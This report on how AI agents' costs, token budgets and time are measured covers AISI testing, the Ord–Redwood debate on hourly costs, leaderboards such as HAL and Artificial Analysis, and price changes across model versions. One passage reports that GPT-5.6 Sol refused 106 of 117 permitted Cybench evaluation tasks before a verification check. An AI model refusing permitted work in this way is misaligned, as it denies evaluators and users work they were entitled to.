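In January 2026, government bodies from nine jurisdictions, including the UK's AISI, reported a joint study of agent testing, *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the cybersecurity part, the researchers tested two anonymous open models, E and F, on 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier tasks from Intercode. Each model had ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, with some further runs at 5 million. The researchers then simulated limits from 10,000 tokens upward.

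Most successes needed far less than 2.5 million tokens, and returns were diminishing before 1 million. On Intercode, Model F passed 50% within 125,000 tokens and finished at about 57%. Model E barely improved on Cybench with 5 million tokens, so Seah and colleagues conclude that the 2.5 million limit hadn't caused its failures there. That conclusion is reasonable for a doubling of the budget, but newer models gained more in AISI's later tests with up to 50 million tokens.

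The two models used similar numbers of tokens when they succeeded, but when they failed, Model F usually gave up long before the limit and Model E kept going. Comparing average cost would make Model E look like the slower solver, when the main difference was how soon each model abandoned a hopeless task.

*Beyond Success Rate* compares an offensive benchmark with a defensive one. On Cybench, agents break into practice systems to find a hidden piece of text. On BOTS v1, they search a company's security logs to answer 31 questions about two past attacks, and earn points for each answer. The table shows three agents' scores at their full budget of $2.10 per attempt and after a replay with a $0.80 cap.

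| Agent | Cybench, $0.80 | Cybench, full budget | BOTS v1, $0.80 | BOTS v1, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |

On Cybench, the larger budget cut GPT-5.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.8 from 36 points to 20, so testing only at $0.80 would have made Opus look much less competent than it was. The later successes also cost more. DeepSeek v4 Flash's first 89 successes cost $30.43 in total, including failures, or $0.34 each. The larger budget added 12 successes for another $18.45, or about $1.54 each.

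On BOTS v1, higher spending did not reliably mean a higher score. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest for $28.80 in total, while GPT-5.5 spent $56.42 and DeepSeek v4 Pro spent $71.82 to score 77.8%. Doubling the spending cap in new runs of DeepSeek v4 Flash raised its score by only 0.9 points, with a 95% interval from −4.9 to +6.9. The paper attributes this to agents often spending the extra money on more searches after they had already missed the key evidence. A separate limit of 250 messages may also have held DeepSeek v4 Flash back, since 14 of its 93 runs hit that limit under the higher cap.

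BOTS v1 has been public since 2017, so some models may have memorized the answers. Given only the question and no tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 50.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 54.9%. A memorized answer can lower the cost of a run, which would make the agent look efficient. But memorization doesn't explain why Opus cost half as much as GPT-5.5, because GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher without tools.

Refusals distort costs even more. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of its 117 Cybench attempts and succeeded in the other 11. The 117 attempts cost $1.55 in total, or $0.14 per success, the lowest of any agent in the comparison. The paper gives $0.42 because it divides the cost of all three attempts at each challenge by the number solved in an average attempt. After the evaluators' account passed an OpenAI verification check, Sol solved 87.2%, although other conditions may have changed between the two sets of runs.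 The 9.4% success rate and low cost in the first set are weak evidence of Sol's competence.

### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether METR's time horizons were growing partly because of heavier spending. He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the number of hours a skilled person would need for that task. An agent that spends $20 on a two-hour task therefore costs $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

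Ord worked from a chart that METR had published with its results for GPT-5, which plots each model's time horizon against a spending limit. METR made the chart by counting every run that hadn't finished within the limit as a failure. Ord couldn't use METR's total spending because METR often lets runs continue long after performance has levelled off.

On the chart's logarithmic scales, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight diagonal line. For each model, Ord drew the cheapest of these lines that touched the model's curve and called the point of contact the "sweet spot". A 10% larger spending limit lengthens the horizon by more than 10% just before that point and by less than 10% just after it.

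Hourly costs at the sweet spots ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Beyond the sweet spots, hourly costs rose steeply. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour at a horizon of 45 minutes and $120 an hour at two hours, or roughly $10 and $240 per task. A horizon 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much per task. At its full horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost $350 an hour.

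Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that the METR trend depends partly on unsustainable spending, and predicted that practical uses of agents would increasingly lag behind the trend. Ord acknowledged several weaknesses in the evidence: the chart covered few models, some gave their answers only at the last moment, and METR had apparently estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from the price of the older o1.

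### The affordable time horizon

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, presents the opposite view in *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* and, with more data, in a 2026 reply to Ord on its blog. Using METR's records of individual runs, the reply divides the estimated cost of each successful run by the cost of paying a person to do the same task. On tasks close to their 50% horizon, leading models typically cost about 3% as much as a person, and the ratio didn't rise from older models to newer ones.

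The reply also estimates how fast horizons would have grown if nobody had been willing to pay more than a fixed fraction of the human cost. This requires an affordable time horizon for each model. The first step is to fit a curve to the model's success rate at each task length. The second is to fit another curve to the share of those successes that cost less than the cap. Multiplying the two gives the chance that the model completes a task of a given length and does so within the cap:

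P(success within the cap) = P(success) × P(cost within the cap, given success)

The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this chance is at least 50%.

Suppose a person costs $120 an hour and an agent's cost is capped at one-eighth of the human cost, which allows $30 for a two-hour task and $45 for a three-hour task. The agent completes 70% of two-hour tasks, and 80% of those successes cost less than $30, so its chance of an affordable success is 56%. It completes 58% of three-hour tasks, and 85% of those successes are within the cap, so its chance of an affordable success is 49%. Its affordable horizon is therefore just under three hours, compared with nearly four without the cap.

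For models released since 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending was capped at one-quarter, one-eighth or one thirty-second of the human cost, or not capped. The similar rates suggest that longer horizons didn't depend on increasing spending relative to wages, since the strictest caps should then have slowed the trend. The estimates under the strictest caps rest on fewer models, because some dropped out.

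### Why the two methods disagree

Ord divides a spending limit that applies to every task by a horizon much shorter than the longest tasks. Suppose an agent's successful runs always cost $2 per human hour, including a few successes on eight-hour tasks. The limit must be at least $16 to keep those successes. They help raise the fitted 50% horizon, which might be two hours. Ord's method then divides $16 by two hours and gets $8 per human hour, four times what the agent spends.

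The reply finds this pattern in GPT-5's runs. The model's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but it needed a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon of one to two hours. As the limit rose above $10, most of the increase in the horizon came from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Across models, the reply estimates that Ord's method overstates the median hourly cost of successful runs by a factor of 9 to 64.

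Prices account for much of the remaining gap. Ord's figures imply a limit of about $240 for GPT-5 to reach a two-hour horizon, whereas about $10 was enough in the reply's data. METR had revised its horizons in the meantime, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the estimates based on o1 were probably far too high. Applying a version of Ord's method to the reply's data gives hourly costs of $5 to $59, all well below the human rate of $120. The finding that some agents cost as much as people therefore doesn't hold up. The upward trend in hourly costs is also doubtful, because it relied heavily on o3 and GPT-5, the two models with estimated prices.

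The reply's own cost estimates are approximate too. METR's records give only the total number of tokens, so the reply multiplies that total by the average of the input and output prices, as if half the tokens were output. In the coding runs that Smékal (2026) analyzed in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, output made up only 2.7% of tokens, and most of the rest was cached input, which is billed at a steep discount. For runs like those, the reply's method would overstate the cost at least ninefold. However, the reply reports that its estimates were close to the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks. An error in this direction would also only make agents look more expensive than they are.

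Its reliance on successful runs is a more serious weakness, because a buyer also pays for the failures. At the 50% horizon there is one failure for every success. If a success costs 3% of the human price and a failure costs five times that, the total is 18% of the human price per success. Failures would have to cost about 32 times as much as successes for the agent to cost as much as a person. Including failures hardly changed the reply's median ratios for most models, though it raised them for o1-preview, o1 and o3. So agents are probably still much cheaper than people on these tasks, but 3% underestimates the cost of a completed task, even without the cost of checking which runs succeeded.

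Agents may also succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them. The reply partly addresses this by repeating the analysis at the 80% horizon, where most runs succeed. Agents' costs were still well below the human cost there.

The two sides agree that spending per task has risen. At a constant 3% of a $120 hourly wage, a 15-minute task costs $0.90 and a four-hour task costs $14.40. The reply's caps also rise in proportion to task length, so its steady doubling times don't show that horizons would have grown as fast if every task had the same budget. AISI used a fixed token limit and found that a low limit made the trend look slower. The reply's evidence is enough to reject the idea that agents are getting more expensive relative to people, but not to separate an agent's competence from its use of a larger budget on longer tasks.

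### Later evidence on horizons and prices

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates METR's horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The usual method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Lengthening a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

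This affects both calculations. If a small improvement can raise an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, a little extra spending may do the same, and each dollar will seem to buy less once the horizon passes half an hour. Some of the steep rise in hourly cost after Ord's sweet spots may come from this feature of the tasks. The reply's doubling times have a similar problem, since one doubling of the horizon doesn't always represent the same gain in competence as another.

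An ability that is too expensive when it first appears may soon become affordable. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, Ord's figure of $350 an hour would fall to $120 in about five months. But the estimate comes from tests of mathematics, science and games, and prices for long agent tasks may fall more slowly.

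Repeating either calculation with the latest agents may be harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that METR's capability measurements were becoming more difficult to make.

### The same task at different costs

An agent may spend very different amounts on the same task, which a model's typical cost can conceal. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. In the most extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another.

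Smékal measured the usual variation more precisely with 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five of these tasks. The runs covered three effort settings and twelve versions of each task description, with 15 repeats of every combination. Costs within a combination typically varied by a factor of 1.34, so about two-thirds of runs cost between 75% and 134% of the median. With that much variation, the most expensive of four runs would cost about 1.9 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to what Bai and colleagues found. Variation of this size would almost never produce a 30-fold difference, so the extreme cases probably have another cause, such as an agent getting stuck. Kimi K3 would rarely have gotten stuck in Smékal's runs, since it solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time.

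Even ordinary variation between runs makes a single task a poor basis for comparing agents' costs. An evaluator would need about 70 runs of each agent to establish that one is 10% cheaper than the other on one task. Most of this variation averages out over 500 tasks.

The average also depends on how people describe the work. When Smékal cut a full specification down to a short account of what the user wanted, costs rose by 29.7% on average and by 115% on one task, with no clear change in the success rate. Two evaluators could therefore report different costs for the same agent on the same software repair because one wrote better instructions.

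A buyer can't predict from an agent's average cost how it would perform under a spending cap. Suppose two agents each solve half their tasks at an average cost of $4 per run. The first spends $1 on every success and $7 on every failure, and the second always spends $4. With a cap of $2 per run, the first agent still solves half its tasks and its average cost drops to $1.50, while the second solves none.

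Agents often use more time or tokens when they fail. In the joint testing exercise, failed runs typically took 3 to 15 times as long as successful ones. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight models solved with 100 that none of them solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on the unsolved tasks, while Kimi-K2 used about 2 million extra.

The models ranked in much the same order by token use on both sets of tasks. This supports giving each agent a single number for speed, as van der Linden's framework does for people, but that number wouldn't show how much longer the agent persists when it is failing. An average cost combines successful and failed runs, so estimating this difference would require separate figures for each.

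Bai and colleagues also ranked each model's four runs on a task from cheapest to most expensive. Success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. Differences in task difficulty can't explain this, because the runs compared were all on the same task. The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files, which suggests that agents were repeating work they had already done. Capping those runs might save money without losing many successes. But some agents may have needed the extra work to recover from an early mistake, and how often that happened can't be determined from the ranking.

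## How leaderboards and live services report cost and time

Most people choose an agent from a leaderboard, without seeing the records of its runs. Several leaderboards now list a cost beside each score, so readers can see when a high score came from heavy spending and when a cheap agent scored nearly as well. But leaderboards usually test each agent at only one or two settings, which gives one or two points on its capability curve. Readers therefore can't tell how an expensive agent would score on a smaller budget, or a cheap one on a larger budget.

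### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to test agents from different developers under the same conditions. Their ICLR 2026 paper covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total. The benchmarks cover coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The researchers ran some models at two effort settings and some benchmarks with two scaffolds, logged every model call, and priced tokens at the rates of 24 September 2025.

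For each benchmark, they plotted accuracy against cost and drew the convex hull, a stricter kind of frontier that allows for buyers who mix two agents. They also included a point with zero cost and zero accuracy to represent using no agent. With that point included, the cheapest agent is on the frontier only if it also has the lowest cost per success, which excludes cheap but useless agents.

On average, fewer than a third of the models were on this frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it for seven of the nine benchmarks, GPT-5 and o4-mini (at low effort) for four each, and DeepSeek R1 for none. Only one benchmark had its most expensive run on the frontier. That count excludes Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, which the researchers didn't run because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

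These results make cheap agents easy to notice. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, Princeton University's *HAL* website lists an o3 agent and an o4-mini agent that both scored 9.2%. Testing the o3 agent cost $111.11, compared with $1.74 for the o4-mini agent. Some apparent advantages of expensive models also disappeared on closer checking. Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 preprint reported that GPT-5 led the much cheaper o4-mini by three points in scientific data analysis, but the two models tie at 30% in the conference version.

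HAL is less useful for judging how much heavy spending improves results. According to the abstract, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but the results support only a weaker claim. In 36 comparisons of a lower and a higher effort setting, accuracy was equal or lower at the higher setting in 21. If effort made no difference, about half the comparisons would go each way, apart from ties, so 21 of 36 is evidence that higher effort didn't reliably help, but not that it reduced accuracy. The high setting was also modest, at 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models, so the result doesn't contradict AISI's finding that much larger budgets raise scores on many benchmarks.

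Which models looked efficient depended on whether usage was measured in tokens or dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens for three of the eight benchmarks it attempted, but on the frontier of accuracy and cost for only one. Its output tokens cost $75 per million at the time, compared with $10 for GPT-5.

Scaffolds affected both accuracy and cost. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171 and scored two points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, which cost $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this ninefold difference in cost to the scaffold, but the models also differed. Their comparisons of two scaffolds with the same model are better evidence of the scaffold's effect. A general-purpose scaffold cost less than a specialized one in 20 of 24 comparisons, but it was usually less accurate.

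A later correction to results on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in published research, showed how much a scaffold can lower an agent's score. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 51.1% at a cost of $412.42 in a scaffold designed for the benchmark. Princeton University researchers later ran the newer Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. It scored 77.8% for $87.16, and 95.5% after the researchers corrected grading errors by hand. Part of the rise came from the newer model, but the researchers report that Claude Code also drastically outperformed the old scaffold. They declared the benchmark solved. The scaffold and the grading had made 51% a misleading estimate of the limit of agents' competence, and readers can't detect either problem from a cost column.

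By November 2026 the site covered 26,597 runs, but the team had paused adding new models to work on measuring reliability. HAL's frontiers therefore cover models from 2025. HAL also doesn't report time. The researchers ran hundreds of tasks at once, and providers' rate limits slowed some of them, so the recorded times would not represent ordinary use.

### Other ways of counting cost

The Allen Institute for AI calculates costs from a fixed set of prices so that agents tested in different months can be compared. Its *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 problems in scientific research. The software records each agent's tokens and converts them to dollars with a frozen copy of a public price list. When the institute updates the copy, it recalculates every agent's cost. The calculation includes the discount for cached input, but not the discounts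 for accepting slower service. A buyer would still have to look up today's prices.

In their results, a simple agent running on GPT-5 mini scored 32% at $0.04 per problem, while the best agent scored 53% at more than ten times the cost. The same simple agent could be twice as expensive and less accurate with Gemini Flash or Llama Scout than with o3 or Claude Sonnet, even though Flash and Scout's tokens cost 3 to 25 times less, because those models took more steps or got stuck in loops.

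AstaBench also labels each agent by whether it used the suite's standard tools. This helps readers separate an agent's competence from its resources, since an agent that searches a better library of scientific papers may find more answers without reasoning any better.

Cost comparisons are easiest to interpret when two scores are nearly equal, because readers don't have to decide how much a percentage point is worth. On ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, GPT-5.5 scored 85.0% at $1.87 per task and Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at $13.62, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. Deep Think cost about seven times as much, though it might have scored nearly as well with less reasoning and at a lower cost.

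The company Artificial Analysis publishes the most detailed figures. In June 2026, it added cost, time and output tokens per task to its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of ten evaluation scores (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78 per task and GPT-5.5 scored 55 at $0.99, both at their highest effort settings. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04. A buyer could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on a task more than 40 times for the price of running Opus 4.8 once, but the index doesn't show what the extra attempts would achieve.

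The score and the cost also use different averages. Artificial Analysis divides the total cost by the total number of tasks, so every task counts equally. The score gives each evaluation a fixed weight, such as 20% for GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. An evaluation with many short questions can therefore lower a model's average cost without affecting its score much.

Artificial Analysis uses "time per task" in two senses on its site. In the Intelligence Index, it is the time a model spends generating tokens, which ranged from 1.5 minutes for Grok 4.3 to 13.5 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page, it is the agent's total running time, excluding setup and grading. If an agent writes for two minutes and waits ten minutes for a test suite, the first measure is two minutes and the second is twelve. The first is closer to the model's own speed, and the second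 is closer to the wait a user would experience.

The coding page covers 322 tasks from three benchmarks, with three attempts at each. It averages the attempts, so a cheap agent that fails a task twice and then solves it gets a third of the credit, even though a buyer with a good checker could have kept the successful attempt. The page lists new input, cached input and output tokens separately, so readers can do their own calculations. It also reports safety refusals. After some of these, a second model finishes the task, so the result is not entirely the work of the listed model.

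### Costs across ten games

Average costs are harder to interpret when some tasks cost far more than others. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) ranked 39 models on ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. The 147,015 matches cost $1.4 million. Poker made up a fifth of the matches but 72.5% of the spending, so a simple average of costs would mostly measure what a model costs to run on poker.

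Their solution is to compare each model's cost per turn with the average model's cost in the same game, and then take the geometric mean of those ratios over all the games:

relative cost = (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀)^(1/10)

Here r₁ is the model's cost per turn in the first game divided by the average for that game, and so on. Suppose one model costs 10 cents a turn at poker and 1 cent at checkers, and another costs 5 cents and 2 cents. A simple average makes the first look much more expensive, at 5.5 cents against 3.5. Their geometric means are equal, because the first costs twice as much at poker and the second costs twice as much at checkers.

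Plomecka and colleagues warn that this measure depends on which models are in the pool, so the frontier can change between releases. But when two models have played the same games, the ratio between their relative costs is the same for any pool, because the averages in the denominators cancel. The pool does matter for models that missed some games, and 11 of the 39 missed poker. New models can still push old ones off the frontier.

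Six models were on the frontier, with costs from 0.13 to 27.74 cents per turn. The strongest, Gemini 4 Carbon, led Gemini 4 Argon by 63 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 59% against it. Carbon cost 3.8 times as much per turn as Argon.

The study also shows how using more reasoning tokens can look like greater skill at particular games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly identical overall ratings in the first release. Opus 5 did better at most of the board games, where it used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol. Sol did better at poker and bargaining, where it used just over twice as many tokens as Opus 5. A test with equal token limits could show how much of the difference would remain, but the cost axis can't, because it averages over all ten games.

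### How often evaluators state costs and budgets

Most leaderboards still don't list costs. Bragg and colleagues compared AstaBench with ten other suites for testing agents, using information from August 2025, and judged that only three, including HAL, took account of cost at least partly. They were making a case for their own suite, and some of the others may have added costs since then. But their count fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that most of the published sources they checked left out the token limit.

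Missing scaffold information makes published scores even harder to compare. Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier results on HAL's nine benchmarks and found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested four or more of their selected models with the same scaffold. A reader who combined scores from separate papers would usually have been comparing different scaffolds as well as different models.

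Developers' launch pages sometimes report a model's performance at more than one cost. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* page plots performance against cost at several effort settings, for a web-search test and a computer-use test. This is closer to a capability curve than what most leaderboards provide. Anthropic describes Sonnet 5's curve as a strict improvement over that of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. If so, Sonnet 5 performs better on these tests at any cost that both models can reach.

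Anthropic corrected one of these charts, for the search test, on 30 June 2026 because the original used a simpler method that underestimated Sonnet 5. The replacement used a budget of 10 million tokens and context compaction, and let the model call tools from code. The model was the same in both charts, so a reader needs to know the method as well as the cost before treating such a curve as a measure of competence.

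### Costs in live use

Agent Arena collects its evidence from people doing their own work. Visitors to the site give tasks to an agent, and the site scores each model's "net improvement" from signals such as whether the agent completed the task, used its tools reliably and responded to the user's directions. On 13 August 2026, Arena (2026) ranked 49 models from 1,793,983 sessions and plotted their scores against the median cost of a task over the previous week. Nine models were on the frontier, including these five:

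| Model and effort setting | Net improvement | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (high) | +12.19% | $1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (extra-high) | +10.86% | $1.38 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | +7.61% | $0.38 |
| GLM 5.2 (max) | +6.74% | $0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (extra-high) | +4.28% | $0.04 |

Claude Opus 5 also appeared at its maximum setting, which cost almost twice as much, at $3.31 per task, and scored slightly lower, at +11.95%, so the extra spending brought no visible gain. Some models on the frontier are also poor value for a buyer with many tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort cost $1.11 and scored +9.78%, whereas sending half the tasks to Opus 5 and half to Qwen3.8 Max would score +9.90% for $1.08, if average costs are in proportion to these medians.

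The median cost per task may understate what a buyer pays on average, because it ignores rare but very expensive tasks. If an agent costs $0.20 on nine tasks in ten and $20 on the tenth, its median is $0.20 and its average is $2.18. Arena also lets readers view the frontier at the 95th percentile of cost, which for this agent would be $20.

Users decide what counts as a task, which affects the comparison. Arena divides each session into tasks, such as rearranging a piece of sheet music for the violin, which might take four exchanges. An agent that misunderstands the request needs more exchanges and so costs more. But if the user gives up after the first bad answer, the failed task costs little. The agent's score should fall, but it would look efficient if judged on cost alone.

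Later tasks in a session also cost more, because the model has to process everything that came before. Arena found that some models looked expensive because they were popular and people had longer sessions with them, so it counts only the first three tasks in each session. This removes much of the bias, but it also leaves out the rest of long sessions, where differences in cost may matter most. Some bias also remains because a user's second and third requests depend on how well the agent did the first task. Even if Arena assigned models to users at random, only the first tasks would be fully comparable.

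The mix of tasks also affects the ranking. Arena labels 69.1% of tasks as office work, 39.0% as general chat and 38.8% as coding, with some tasks in more than one category. Claude Opus 5 at high effort led overall and in office work, but GPT-5.6 Sol led in coding, and Opus 5 at maximum effort led in chat. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model on the frontier, ranked more than twenty places lower in chat than in coding, so it could be good value for a programmer but a poor choice for someone who mainly wants to chat.

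People may also give harder work to models they trust more. That would raise a strong model's cost, lower its score, and make a cheap model look better than it is. The opposite could happen if users gave their simplest requests to the most famous model. A fixed benchmark avoids both problems because every agent gets the same tasks. Arena's figures are better evidence of what agents cost in ordinary use than of how competent they are.

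### What the dollars measure

A run's cost in dollars is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by their prices, which providers can change at any time. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. An evaluator who had saved the logs of the first o3 runs could recalculate their cost as a fifth of the original without rerunning anything. Providers schedule some price changes in advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026) reported in October that Google's introductory prices for Gemini 4 Argon would rise on 1 December to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A frontier drawn with the introductory prices would then be out of date.

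Not everyone pays list prices, either. Artificial Analysis points out that many people pay for coding agents by subscription instead of by the token. Its cost figures also leave out computers, engineers and supervision. For a company that has people check every result, supervision could easily cost more than the tokens.

Agents reread the record of their earlier steps at each new step, so much of their input can qualify for the lower rate that providers charge for cached input. Artificial Analysis reports that the share of input served from the cache varies significantly with how a provider routes requests. Two evaluators could therefore run the same agent, count the same number of tokens and get different bills.

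Developers can also change the discount itself. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut most of its token prices by 20% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and the price of reading stored tokens by 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million. Anthropic claims that typical work costs about 40% less, partly because the new model uses fewer tokens. How much of the saving comes from efficiency depends on the work. For example, a run that reads 2 million stored tokens, adds 100,000 new ones to storage and writes 60,000 would cost $3.13 at the old prices and $2.10 at the new ones, about a third less for the same tokens.

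A new tokenizer can raise costs even when token prices stay the same. Claude Opus 4.7 had the same token prices as its predecessor, but it split the same text into about 30% more tokens, according to The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases*. An analysis of more than 483 user submissions found that tokens per request rose 37.4%. The change also affects any test with a token limit. If the same text takes 30% more tokens, a limit of 1 million tokens holds 23% less text for the newer model than for the older one.

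The scaffold can change cost as much as the model does. *ParetoSaddler* (Qian, Park and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and used software to repeatedly revise the scaffold's prompts, tools and control logic, keeping revisions that improved quality or lowered cost. On new tasks from the Gaia2 smartphone benchmark, quality rose from 56.22% to 62.89%, while the cost per task fell from $0.78 to $0.45. On ClawMark, another agent benchmark, quality rose from 70.86% to 81.35% and the cost fell from $1.17 to $1.01. A leaderboard that tests each model in only one scaffold can therefore underrate the competence and overstate the cost of any model that the scaffold doesn't suit.

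Evaluators can't be certain that a model's name always refers to the same model. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice, and that a service that resells access to models could supply versions with different numerical precision under one name. Such versions may differ in speed and accuracy. Recording the provider and date, along with the count of each kind of token, would at least let readers see when two results might describe different systems.

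### Three versions of Claude Sonnet

In 2026, Claude Sonnet's cost per task diverged from its price per token twice, in opposite directions. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5 in June, it planned to charge the same standard price per token as for Sonnet 4.6. But Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) found that at maximum effort Sonnet 5 cost $2.29 per Intelligence Index task, about twice as much as Sonnet 4.6 and about 15% more than the larger Opus 4.8. The other costs in the table are calculated from these comparisons.

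| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | $3 / $15 | about $1.15 |
| Sonnet 5, planned standard price | $3 / $15 | $2.29 |
| Sonnet 5, introductory price | $2 / $10 | about $1.53 |
| Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | about $2.00 |

Artificial Analysis attributes the whole increase to token use. Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more output per task, and on two tests of professional work it took about three times as many turns. More turns mean reading the record more often, which is presumably why the cost rose by more than the output did. In return, its score rose by six points. (Artificial Analysis had put Opus 4.8 at $1.78 two weeks earlier, which would make Sonnet 5 about 29% more expensive, so its estimate for Opus seems to have changed.)

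On 10 August, Anthropic made Sonnet 5's introductory price permanent, having originally offered it only until September. At that price, Sonnet 5 costs $1.53 per task, which is less than Opus 4.8 by either estimate. Its competence, speed and token use did not change, but its cost on a Pareto plot would have fallen by a third.

Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compared Sonnet 4.6 with Sonnet 5, at the latter's introductory price, by running each model five times on 15 tasks. On three code-upgrade tasks, Sonnet 5 cost $2.01 per run and Sonnet 4.6 cost $0.55. On twelve software design tasks, Sonnet 5 was 12% cheaper. Microsoft attributes the difference to a smaller increase in tokens on the design tasks, but its medians show a larger increase there. Sonnet 5 used 12 times as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6 on design tasks and 10 times as many on upgrades. Cached input, which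 costs a tenth as much as new input, may explain the difference in cost. A few very expensive runs could also have raised the average for the upgrades.

Whether the extra spending on code upgrades was worthwhile depends on the definition of success. Sonnet 5 attempted the right task in every run and Sonnet 4.6 in 60% of them. Dividing cost by that rate gives $2.01 per run that attempted the right task for Sonnet 5 and $0.92 for Sonnet 4.6, which narrows the gap from 3.7 times to 2.2 times. But neither model got the new configuration right in any run, so both had an infinite cost per success for a customer who needed a finished upgrade.

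Microsoft used each model's default effort setting, as the article's author acknowledged in reply to a reader. This may explain why Sonnet 5 cost much more in these tests even though Anthropic showed it doing better than Sonnet 4.6 at every cost. A newer model can perform better at any given cost and still cost more by default, if its default setting has it do more work. Artificial Analysis found that Sonnet 5 took about six times as many turns at maximum effort as at low effort on GDPval-AA. To separate competence from spending, an evaluator would have to compare the two models at settings that cost the same.

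Sonnet 5.5 lowered the cost per task in September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) lists the same token prices as for Sonnet 5, but reports that the new model costs up to 30% less per task because it uses far fewer tokens, and that it generates output at least 30% faster. Both figures come from Anthropic's own tests, and the 30% saving is the best case. If the full saving applied to the Intelligence Index, the cost would fall from $1.53 to about $1.07, slightly less than for Sonnet 4.6.

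By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens than its predecessor to complete the index but cost about 20% more, so the total cost per output token had roughly doubled. Whether GPT-5.5 was more efficient than its predecessor therefore depends on whether efficiency is measured in tokens or dollars.
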